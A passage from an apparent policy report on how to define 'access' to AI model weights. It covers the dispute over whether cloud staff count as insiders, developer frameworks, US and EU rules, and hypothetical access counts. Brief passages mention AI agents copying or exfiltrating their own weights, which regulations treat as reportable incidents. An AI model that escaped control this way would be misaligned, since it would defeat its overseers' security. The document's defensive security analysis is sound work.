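- **More capable models:** ASL-3 has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold. By then a model might speed up AI research a great deal, so that other developers and states would have strong reasons to steal it.

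Greenblatt also suspected that Anthropic had not met its older, stricter standard, though he accepted that it might have met it with temporary measures. He thought that the models of the time posed limited danger and that other companies had made weaker commitments.

Anthropic's change excluded sophisticated insiders but kept criminal hackers in scope. A hacker who takes over a researcher's laptop has the researcher's permissions, and most controls that would stop the hacker would also stop the researcher. A physical security key makes a stolen password useless, but it does less against someone who already controls the machine the researcher logs in from. Excluding sophisticated insiders therefore saves the company less work than it first appears to, unless the company relies heavily on keeping outsiders away from its employees' accounts.

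Anthropic's claim that few employees could steal a model is harder to assess, because Anthropic did not publish the number. It did have controls on the people it had put out of scope, such as requiring a second person to authorise any employee who needs the weights. The change affected what Anthropic promised, but there is no public evidence that it removed any protection.

### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

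In November 2025, the argument moved to people who don't work for Anthropic at all. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude as well as Amazon and Google. His argument in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) has five steps:

1. Anthropic's policy promises protection from corporate espionage teams.
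2. Claude's weights are on servers in many ordinary data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, the company's own espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to those servers.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running server without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic is therefore not protected from a group it has promised to be protected from.

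Habryka considered whether two exclusions in Anthropic's policy might cover such a team. The first is for about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can devise new attacks using unknown software flaws. He thought this did not apply, since a company that owns the building would not need a new attack. The second is for sophisticated insiders, but he and the people he consulted took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

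He thought the theft he described was unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the following year at about 6 per cent. He also said that hosting the weights there was not especially reckless. He objected instead that Anthropic's written promise did not match what it was doing.

The fourth step can be challenged on technical grounds. One commenter pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, which give the company's staff no ordinary way to read a customer's server memory. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have often bypassed its protections. Later attacks on confidential computing support his view.

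Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, and that "cloud environments are no different". He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the three companies, but that he could not discuss particular partnerships. His answer fits the policy's requirement that Anthropic document how models in a partner's environment meet the standard, but it did not settle whether the protections would stop the partner's own executives. According to Habryka, Clinton then added briefly that the May amendment dealt with the concern.

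Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said the amendment put the theft Habryka described outside the policy. He considered it natural to group together everyone with authorised access, whichever company employs them, citing a definition of insider threats from the US government's cybersecurity agency. In his view, such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and a company has its own motives for keeping the group small and vetted. He also doubted that the three companies had teams whose job was to steal from business partners.

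Both readings have some support in the documents. A commenter found that RAND's report lists reducing risks from "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" as a key goal of level 3. The "e.g." implies that others could count, but almost everywhere else the report mentions only employees. In Anthropic's list of attackers, the footnote about insiders is attached to "internal employees", which favours Habryka's reading.

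Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would count 2,000 to 3,000 people as sophisticated insiders, whereas he and other readers had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that more of these people would be inside Anthropic than outside it, and that he did not think thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation was irrelevant because the footnote refers to access to systems that process weights, and a data-centre executive can physically reach such a system without permission to read anything on it.

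Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and that he had asked colleagues but still did not know why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way. He considered a partner's employees to be attackers the policy covered if they could touch the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details.

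This clarification changed what the two disagreed about. If a data-centre technician is in scope, Anthropic has to be able to stop her, so Habryka's fourth step depends on hardware, locks and supervision. He still thought Anthropic could not stop her. Neither could show who was right from public evidence, because Anthropic does not publish the details of its arrangements with cloud providers.

In order of preference, Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for its major computing providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Karnofsky said he would argue for a clearer policy next time.

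### Three meanings of access

Much of the exchange came from using one word for three things: authorised access, potential access, and access to a system that processes the weights, which may or may not allow a person to copy them. The groups of people who have each kind overlap, but none of them contains the others:

| Person | Authorised to access the weights? | Could get a usable copy alone? | Access to a system that processes them? |
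|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who may read the files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Researcher who may run the model only through an interface that blocks copying | In a limited sense | No | Yes |
| Identity administrator who can add himself to the readers | No | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Technician at a cloud provider, beside a running server | No | Depends on her equipment and on who is watching | Yes, physically |
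| Contractor who can start one sealed job on the cluster | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows that authorisation is not always the larger danger. Karnofsky observed that a company can protect itself very well, or hardly at all, against people with authorised access. Habryka himself drew a similar distinction between permission to access weights and permission to move them to another machine or work on them without detailed logging.

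The select agent rules cover potential access, so whether the technician has access depends on whether the freezer is locked or she is escorted. Anthropic's footnote defined access in terms of the system that processes the weights, but Karnofsky had read it as being about authorisation. A definition based on the processing system lets a developer work out who has access by listing accounts and door passes, but it misses the identity administrator and includes the contractor.

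When a laboratory decides that someone has access to a select agent, it takes on duties, such as getting the person checked, but when Anthropic classed someone as having access to its processing systems, its promise to stop that person no longer applied. A broad definition of access therefore makes the select agent rules stricter, whereas it made Anthropic's commitment weaker. This explains why the company's critics, who wanted more security, argued for the narrow reading. If the footnote had instead required Anthropic to vet everyone with access to these systems, the critics would have had reason to prefer the broad reading, which covered 3,000 people rather than 100.

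### What replaced the wording in 2026

The footnote lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a category of "basic" insider risk and mentions "sophisticated insiders" only in its record of past changes. Anthropic has also stopped listing the controls that each future level of capability requires, because it found such lists "overly rigid". Under the policy, a developer should instead make a strong argument that certain people will not be able to cause catastrophic harm.

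The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit itself to following alone. Its own plan for weapons risks is to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections it already has. The recommendations become more demanding as models improve:

| What the models can do | Whom the recommended security should address |
|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and fairly small teams, with precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
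| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Well-resourced groups, with security roughly at RAND's level 4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including AI research | Any group, including those backed by leading states, and "insiders with maximal levels of access" |

For the most capable models, the controls would have to protect against employees and contractors, including the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. This recommendation reverses the approach of May 2025, when a footnote put the people with the most access out of scope. Besides preventing theft, the controls are meant to stop insiders from misusing the model through internal tools or altering it without permission.

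Anthropic still doesn't define access or say whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders. The recommendation about the strongest models is relevant to Habryka's case, though. Companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. A developer could then perhaps disregard the possibility that Google or Microsoft would steal its model from their own servers, but it would still have to consider a technician acting on her own.

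Anthropic now also plans, for its most capable models, to keep logs of all critical AI development and search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, a term it extends to "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Anthropic does not say that an AI system can have access to weights, but it comes close by calling one an insider. Under the policy, the company also undertakes to keep following the safeguards it describes in its regular Risk Reports or to report any changes.

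In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of measures it intended to take. It planned to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights", give researchers tools that do not touch the weights directly, monitor who accesses the weights, and plant fake weights as traps. These measures all concern the weight files themselves. Seven months later, the footnote defining insiders referred more vaguely to systems that process the weights.

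### Other developers

OpenAI's published rules, such as the requirement that several people approve access to stored weights, govern permission. These rules record who has authorised access and can reduce the number of people who have it, but on their own they don't identify the administrators who could change the rules.

The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, came closer to the select agent test. One of its security levels called for changing the company's tools so that people outside the core research team would not have "unilateral access" to the raw model, with exceptions for business need. Unilateral access means that one person can reach the weights without anyone else's agreement, which is very close to the select agent test of opening every barrier without help. Higher levels extended the restriction. In 2025 the company replaced its own scale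 with recommendations tied to RAND's levels. This gave it a scale shared by several developers but dropped the explicit mention of acting alone.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 limited access to a core research team for models Meta judged to be high risk, and to a small number of experts for those it judged critical, with protections against hacking and exfiltration in both cases. The framework did not distinguish using a model from holding its weights, so the limits could mean that only these people may send the model questions, or that only they may read the weight files. A developer might want both restrictions for a dangerous model, but the group allowed to read the files should be much smaller than the group allowed to send questions.

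The select agent rules require a laboratory to give the government a list of the people with access, and inspectors can check that list against who can open the locks. A developer's framework normally gives neither the names nor the number of people with access, so an outsider can't tell whether a core research team has 15 members or 500.

### State laws in the US

California was the first American state to address model weights in a safety law for the largest developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers employees as well as outsiders, and it concerns the act of modifying or transferring weights rather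 than the ability to do so.

The Act defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts, but it does not define access. The word appears in the reporting rules, which require developers to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days. One type of incident is unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, if this results in death or bodily injury.

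That condition leaves out most thefts. Suppose Carla adds herself to the list of readers and sells a copy of the weights to a rival company. She has accessed and exfiltrated them without authorisation, but the theft is not an incident of this type unless someone is hurt. Under the select agent rules, a laboratory has to report a theft whether or not anyone is harmed. California's condition spares developers from reporting every suspicious login, but officials may learn of a stolen model only after someone has used it to injure people.

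The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, took a broader view. Its list of safety incidents included theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorised access and "escape" of a frontier model's weights. An event on the list counted if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. "Escape" seems to cover weights that leave without a human thief, for example because an AI agent copied them. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

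The legislature's bill did not define access either. This omission matters less in a reporting rule than in a vetting rule. Officials investigating a theft can usually tell from the developer's records whether the person had permission, but a developer deciding whom to vet needs to know, before anyone tries, who could take the weights.

### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail about this requirement, but a code of practice published in July 2025 adds some. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft signed it, while Meta declined.

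Signatories commit to keeping the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of a model acceptable. They set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, but signatories may use others that achieve the same aim. A developer should keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, similar to the registered space in the select agent rules. It should authorise only the software and people that need access, and review those authorisations regularly. Because the authorisations cover software, they include the release program and its service account, whereas the select agent definition of access covers only individuals.

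Under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach can also include a model exfiltrating its own weights. Signatories must report such breaches, normally within five days.

The code's most useful provision for defining access concerns background checks. Signatories are to check employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, permission to read or change unreleased weights or the systems that manage access to them. The code does not present this as a definition of access, but it largely serves as one. "Might reasonably obtain" covers people who have no permission yet, much as "the ability to gain possession" does, and "reasonably" gives a developer grounds for leaving out someone who would have to break in. Because the provision includes systems that manage access, it also covers Carla and David, who never touch the weights in their ordinary work, and anyone who can edit the policy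 of a key service. It would probably cover Farid too, since he can reset the login of someone who controls such a system.

The background-check provision is weaker for the people Habryka was worried about. It covers employees and contractors, and a technician employed by Amazon or Microsoft is not obviously the developer's employee or contractor. The code separately calls for restrictions on physical access to the machines that hold the weights, but a developer could follow the background-check provision exactly and still leave everyone at its cloud provider unchecked.

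## Candidate definitions tested on one example

A definition of access to model weights could be based on possession, permission, systems or ability, and existing rules include versions of all four. The choice largely determines how many people count as having access. For one hypothetical developer, four candidate definitions give totals from 40 people to just over a million.

### Four definitions

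1. **Literal definition:** an individual has access at any point in time when the individual has possession of model weights (for example, the ability to carry, use or manipulate them) or the ability to gain possession of them.
2. **Permission definition:** a person has access if the developer has given them permission to read the weights.
3. **System definition:** a person has access if they have access to any system that processes the weights.
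4. **Ability definition:** a person has access if, acting alone and without defeating an adequate barrier, they can obtain a usable copy of the weights.

The literal definition is HHS's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, with "model weights" in place of "select agent or toxin". It counts anyone who can use the model as having access to the weights.

The ability definition combines several rulings by the Federal Select Agent Program, but it is not an official text. Under those rulings, a visitor with an escort has no access, which is why the definition says "acting alone". An unapproved cleaner may work without an escort only if something more than the usual freezer lock protects the agent, so a barrier has to be "adequate" for the situation. "Usable copy" has no equivalent in the rulings, because nobody can encrypt a tube of bacteria or split it into eight unusable parts.

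Here, a person acts alone if nobody else has to help or approve. An AI agent that follows her instructions does not count as somebody else. She still obtains a copy if a program fetches it for her. A barrier is adequate if the developer has tested it, nobody knows of an unrepaired way around it, and she cannot open or change it with the permissions she has or could give herself.

The closest published wording is the background-check provision in the European Union's code of practice, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. Its phrase "might reasonably obtain" does not specify whether the person would need help, so it arguably covers an engineer who could get permission only by asking a colleague. The ability definition would exclude her until the colleague agreed. Google DeepMind's former phrase "unilateral access" covered only the part about acting alone.

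### The invented developer

Suppose a developer has one leading model and rents its clusters from a cloud provider. Six groups of people have something to do with the model, and nobody belongs to more than one:

- 40 researchers have permission to read the weight files.
- 200 engineers run jobs on the same clusters. They can't read the files, and software isolates their jobs from the jobs that load the weights.
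- 60 programmers can change the code of the release pipeline, which reads the weights under a service account. Nobody has to approve their changes.
- 20 administrators run the storage, keys and accounts, and any of them could give themselves permission to read the weights.
- 300 of the cloud provider's staff can enter the rooms that contain the servers, which are in locked cages with alarms.
- 1,000,000 customers send questions to the model through an inference endpoint.

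The first four groups work for the developer, and all 320 of those people have accounts on the clusters.

| Group | Literal | Permission | System | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 200 engineers | Yes | No | Yes | No, while the isolation works |
| 60 programmers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 20 administrators | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 300 cloud staff | Yes | No | Depends on what access to a system means | No, while the cages and alarms are adequate |
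| 1,000,000 customers | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **1,000,620** | **40** | **320 or 620** | **120** |

### The literal definition

Under the literal definition, the customers have access because they can use the model. The cloud provider's staff also have access because the definition sets no limit on how hard a person might have to try.

Laboratories and inspectors have worked with this definition's wording since 2005, so a regulator that adopted it could draw on their experience. Using it would also be cautious, since the list of people with access would include everyone who could steal the weights.

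But 99.9 per cent of the 1,000,620 people on the list are customers. At its 2024 rate of 4,210 approvals a year, the select agent program would take nearly 240 years to process the whole list. The select agent rules would also require the developer to notify the government immediately whenever it closed a customer's account.

Deleting the word "use" would not solve the problem, because a customer who fine-tunes a model through the provider's service is arguably manipulating its weights. A regulator would also have to delete "manipulate" and then decide, as the select agent program has done through guidance, how much effort counts. The result would be close to the ability definition.

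### The permission definition

The permission definition gives 40 names, which the developer can get from the storage service's records. Two auditors working separately should produce the same list, and an employee can find out whether she is on it. This is the right list for some purposes, such as when a developer finds a copied file on somebody's laptop and needs to know whether that person had permission to copy it.

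The list is too short to use for vetting because it leaves out the 60 programmers and 20 administrators, who make up two-thirds of the people who could take a copy of the weights without help.

A developer that relies on this count may also misdirect its effort. Experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have permission to read a leading model's weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number fell sharply, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

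If the developer takes the stricter advice and reduces its readers from 40 to 15, its permission count falls by more than 60 per cent, but the number of people who could take a copy alone falls only from 120 to 95. Requiring a second person to approve pipeline changes would reduce that number by 60 instead of 25, without changing the permission count or inconveniencing any researcher who reads the files.

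The permission count can also be too high. The company might list all 40 researchers as authorised to use the weights even if they all worked through an interface that blocked copying.

### The system definition

The system definition is circular because it defines access to weights in terms of access to a machine. The number of people with access is 320 if access to a machine means having an account on it, and 620 if being able to walk up to it is enough. This ambiguity was part of the dispute over Anthropic's footnote on insiders.

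Once someone has settled that question, an auditor could easily check the list by comparing the device register that the EU code recommends with the account lists and door passes for each device.

The list also wouldn't change if someone discovered a flaw in the isolation between jobs, because the 200 engineers are already included. RAND advises developers that want to stop insiders and cybercrime groups to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, which is a reason to include people who shouldn't be able to get the weights but might.

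The disadvantage is that the developer has to vet 320 people, although only 120 could take a copy alone. An engineer whose jobs never touch the weights gets the same scrutiny as an administrator who can edit the key policy. Checks on so many people may also become a formality.

The system definition is broad, but it can still miss important people. In the example, all 20 administrators have accounts on the clusters. Suppose instead that eight of them manage only the staff directory, which runs on separate machines. The count would fall to 312, but those eight could still add themselves to the group that reads the weights and take a copy without help.

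### The ability definition

The ability definition counts the researchers, the programmers and the administrators. These 120 people are the ones a thief would most want to bribe or hack, because any of them could deliver the model alone. The count also changes when the developer's defences change:

| Defences | Who has access | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As described | Researchers, programmers, administrators | 120 |
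| A second person must approve pipeline changes | Researchers, administrators | 60 |
| A second person must also approve each request to read the weights | Administrators | 20 |
| The isolation between jobs fails, and there are no approval rules | All of the above and the engineers | 320 |
| The isolation fails, and physical access is also enough | Everyone except the customers | 620 |

The figure of 20 leaves out researchers with temporary approvals. Under the select agent rule, a person can have access "at any point in time", and a researcher whose colleague has approved her request can copy the files until the approval expires. If six researchers have approvals one afternoon, 26 people have access then. A laboratory has to get people approved before they have access, so the developer would have to vet all 40 researchers in advance. Requiring a colleague's approval makes theft harder but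 doesn't reduce the number of people to vet. Approval of a pipeline change works differently because it covers only the change that the second person has seen.

**Judgement.** Someone has to decide which barriers are adequate, and experts disagree. RAND describes a heated debate among its experts about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold weights. Some considered such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. Suppose the developer introduces a limit. An auditor who trusts it might leave out the programmers, expecting somebody to stop them before a copy got out, and report 60 people. An auditor who doesn't trust it would report 120. Both would count the researchers, who already work with the weights.

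The 300 cloud staff are an even harder case, because Habryka and his critics could not settle whether people beside a running server could read the weights from it. An auditor would have to answer that question, or at least decide whether the cages and alarms would keep the staff from getting enough time with the server to do this.

**Upkeep.** Suppose that on Monday a researcher publishes a flaw in the isolation software. The flaw lets any job read other jobs' files on the same server, and the developer installs the repair on Thursday. For three days, 320 people have access, although nobody's permissions have changed. The developer could not vet 200 engineers in that time, but it could stop their jobs until Thursday or move the weights elsewhere, as a laboratory does with pathogens before an unapproved repair crew arrives.

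Keeping the list accurate therefore takes permanent staff. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, many people have access to a large language model's weights because so many teams contribute to the model. The paper recommends giving access only to individuals who need it, and only for as long as they need it. It also describes a dedicated team that continuously monitors who has access to which part of the infrastructure, looking for unusual behaviour and for access it can remove. The EU code suggests checking authorisations at least every six months, which is enough to find a permission someone forgot to cancel but not a flaw that lasts three days.

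### Two people acting together

The ability definition leaves out people who could steal the weights only with an accomplice. When a second person has to approve pipeline changes, none of the 60 programmers counts as having access, although any two of them could still steal the weights together.

Nevo calculates that the approval rule roughly halves the risk from this group, from a 70 per cent chance that at least one programmer is untrustworthy to a 34 per cent chance that at least two are. The risk counts as zero under the ability definition.

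A developer could extend the definition to people who need one accomplice, but it would have to count only pairs in which neither person could succeed alone. Otherwise the definition would again include the million customers, because anyone could get the weights with the help of one dishonest researcher. The 60 programmers form 1,770 such pairs. A list of pairs would be tedious to maintain, so it would be simpler to keep vetting the programmers even after they can no longer act alone.

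### Graded definitions

A developer doesn't have to treat everyone on its list alike. The Federal Select Agent Program already demands an FBI check of some people, a suitability assessment as well of others, and only an escort for visitors. A graded definition for weights could distinguish between people who hold the weights, people who control the barriers around them, and people who use the model:

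| Grade | People in the example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Holders | 40 researchers | Vetting before and during the job, a log of each time they read the weights, and a narrower interface where their work allows it |
| Barrier controllers | 60 programmers and 20 administrators | The same vetting, a second person's approval for changes, and logs they cannot edit |
| Users | 1,000,000 customers | Terms of use, monitoring, and identity checks before they can use the most dangerous abilities |

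The holders and barrier controllers are the same 120 people who have access under the ability definition. Grading adds duties for the customers without implying that they could take the weights. It also lets the developer keep vetting programmers who can no longer act alone, because they still control a barrier.

The 200 engineers and 300 cloud staff fit none of the three grades, because barriers keep them away from the weights. In their case, the developer should be responsible for testing the isolation software and the cages, and for supervising these people or moving the weights when a barrier fails.

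*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal for what developers should tell regulators, grades access in a similar way. Developers would report approximately how many employees and contractors can use an internal model, how many can fine-tune it, and how many have access to its weights. Access to a retired model's weights would count if the model were still highly capable. Developers would also report how many people can use versions with reduced safety filters. Those people might be able to get dangerous help without copying anything.

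These numbers would be useful to a regulator, but the developer in this example could truthfully report that 40, 120, 320 or 620 people have access to its weights, depending on the definition of access. A regulator comparing two companies might conclude that the one with the smaller number was safer when it had only used a narrower definition. The proposal has separate categories for using a model and having its weights, but these do not settle how to classify an administrator who has never done either.

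Managers also have a reason to move people out of the holder grade if holders have the most burdensome duties. Suppose a manager gives 30 of the 40 researchers a tool that runs their code on the same machines as the weights, and reclassifies them as users. The number of holders falls to ten, but any of the 30 could still write code that saves the weights to a file. The reclassification would be correct if the tool returned only test results. A regulator that saw only the number of people in each grade could not tell the two cases apart.

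The incentive can also be reversed, as it was under Anthropic's 2025 footnote, which excluded threats from people with access to the processing systems from the company's security promise. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes Anthropic's explanation from February 2026 that defending against sophisticated insiders would take security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The explanation is candid, but the exclusion means the company has less to defend against if it classifies a doubtful case as a sophisticated insider.

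A graded definition can reduce both problems. Moving someone to a higher grade should add duties and never remove protection against that person. Moving someone to a lower grade should require the developer to name the barrier that now stops them and show that it works. The developer still has to use some judgement, but must record it in writing.

### What an auditor can check

The easiest definitions to audit are poor guides to who could steal the weights. An auditor can check the permission list with one query, and the system list with account records and door passes. To check the ability list, she has to work out everyone's effective access and then judge whether each barrier would hold.

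Checking a sample of people is a poor way to find out who has access. Suppose five of the 200 engineers still have permission to read the weights from an earlier project. An auditor who examines 20 engineers at random has a 41 per cent chance of finding any of the five. Software can compare all 200 accounts with the permission records, so the auditor's time is better spent checking the barriers.

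She could give a tester an ordinary engineer's account and ask him to get the weights. RAND's measures for stopping the most capable states' routine operations include manual and automated attempts to steal weights, and the EU code lists frequent tests by simulated attackers. If the tester succeeds, all 200 engineers go on the list. If he fails, that is weaker evidence, because a more skilled attacker might have succeeded.

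A developer can combine an easily audited list with one that follows the risk more closely. It would start with the 620 people counted under the system definition and add anyone who can change permissions from elsewhere, such as the eight directory administrators. It could then remove a group only if it named the barrier that keeps the group out and provided test results.

In the example, the developer would have to defend its claims that the isolation software stops the 200 engineers and that the cages and alarms stop the 300 cloud staff. If both claims hold, 120 people remain on the access list. An auditor examines the two barriers instead of investigating 500 people, and if a claim fails, that group goes back on the list. The Defense Department already places a similar burden on contractors that want to leave a computer system out of a security assessment. *Risk Reporting for Developers'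 Internal AI Model Use* argues that if developers do not explain what they leave out, outsiders cannot tell a deliberate omission from a gap. The same applies to people a developer leaves off an access list.

Under this method, errors in the developer's account of its barriers could leave hundreds of people off the list at once. The account would also help a thief plan a theft, which is a good reason to keep it confidential. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends sending regulators the details of insider protections in a separate confidential annex. With such an annex, the public would still have to trust the regulator's judgement.

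The barrier needed to leave a group off the list of people with access could be stronger for more dangerous models, much as the select agent program demands more protection for Tier 1 agents. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at its level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. For an older model, locked cages with alarms might be enough to leave the 300 cloud staff off the list. For a model that could help someone develop a new biological weapon, the developer might have to include them unless it also encrypted the servers' memory and kept the keys from the provider.
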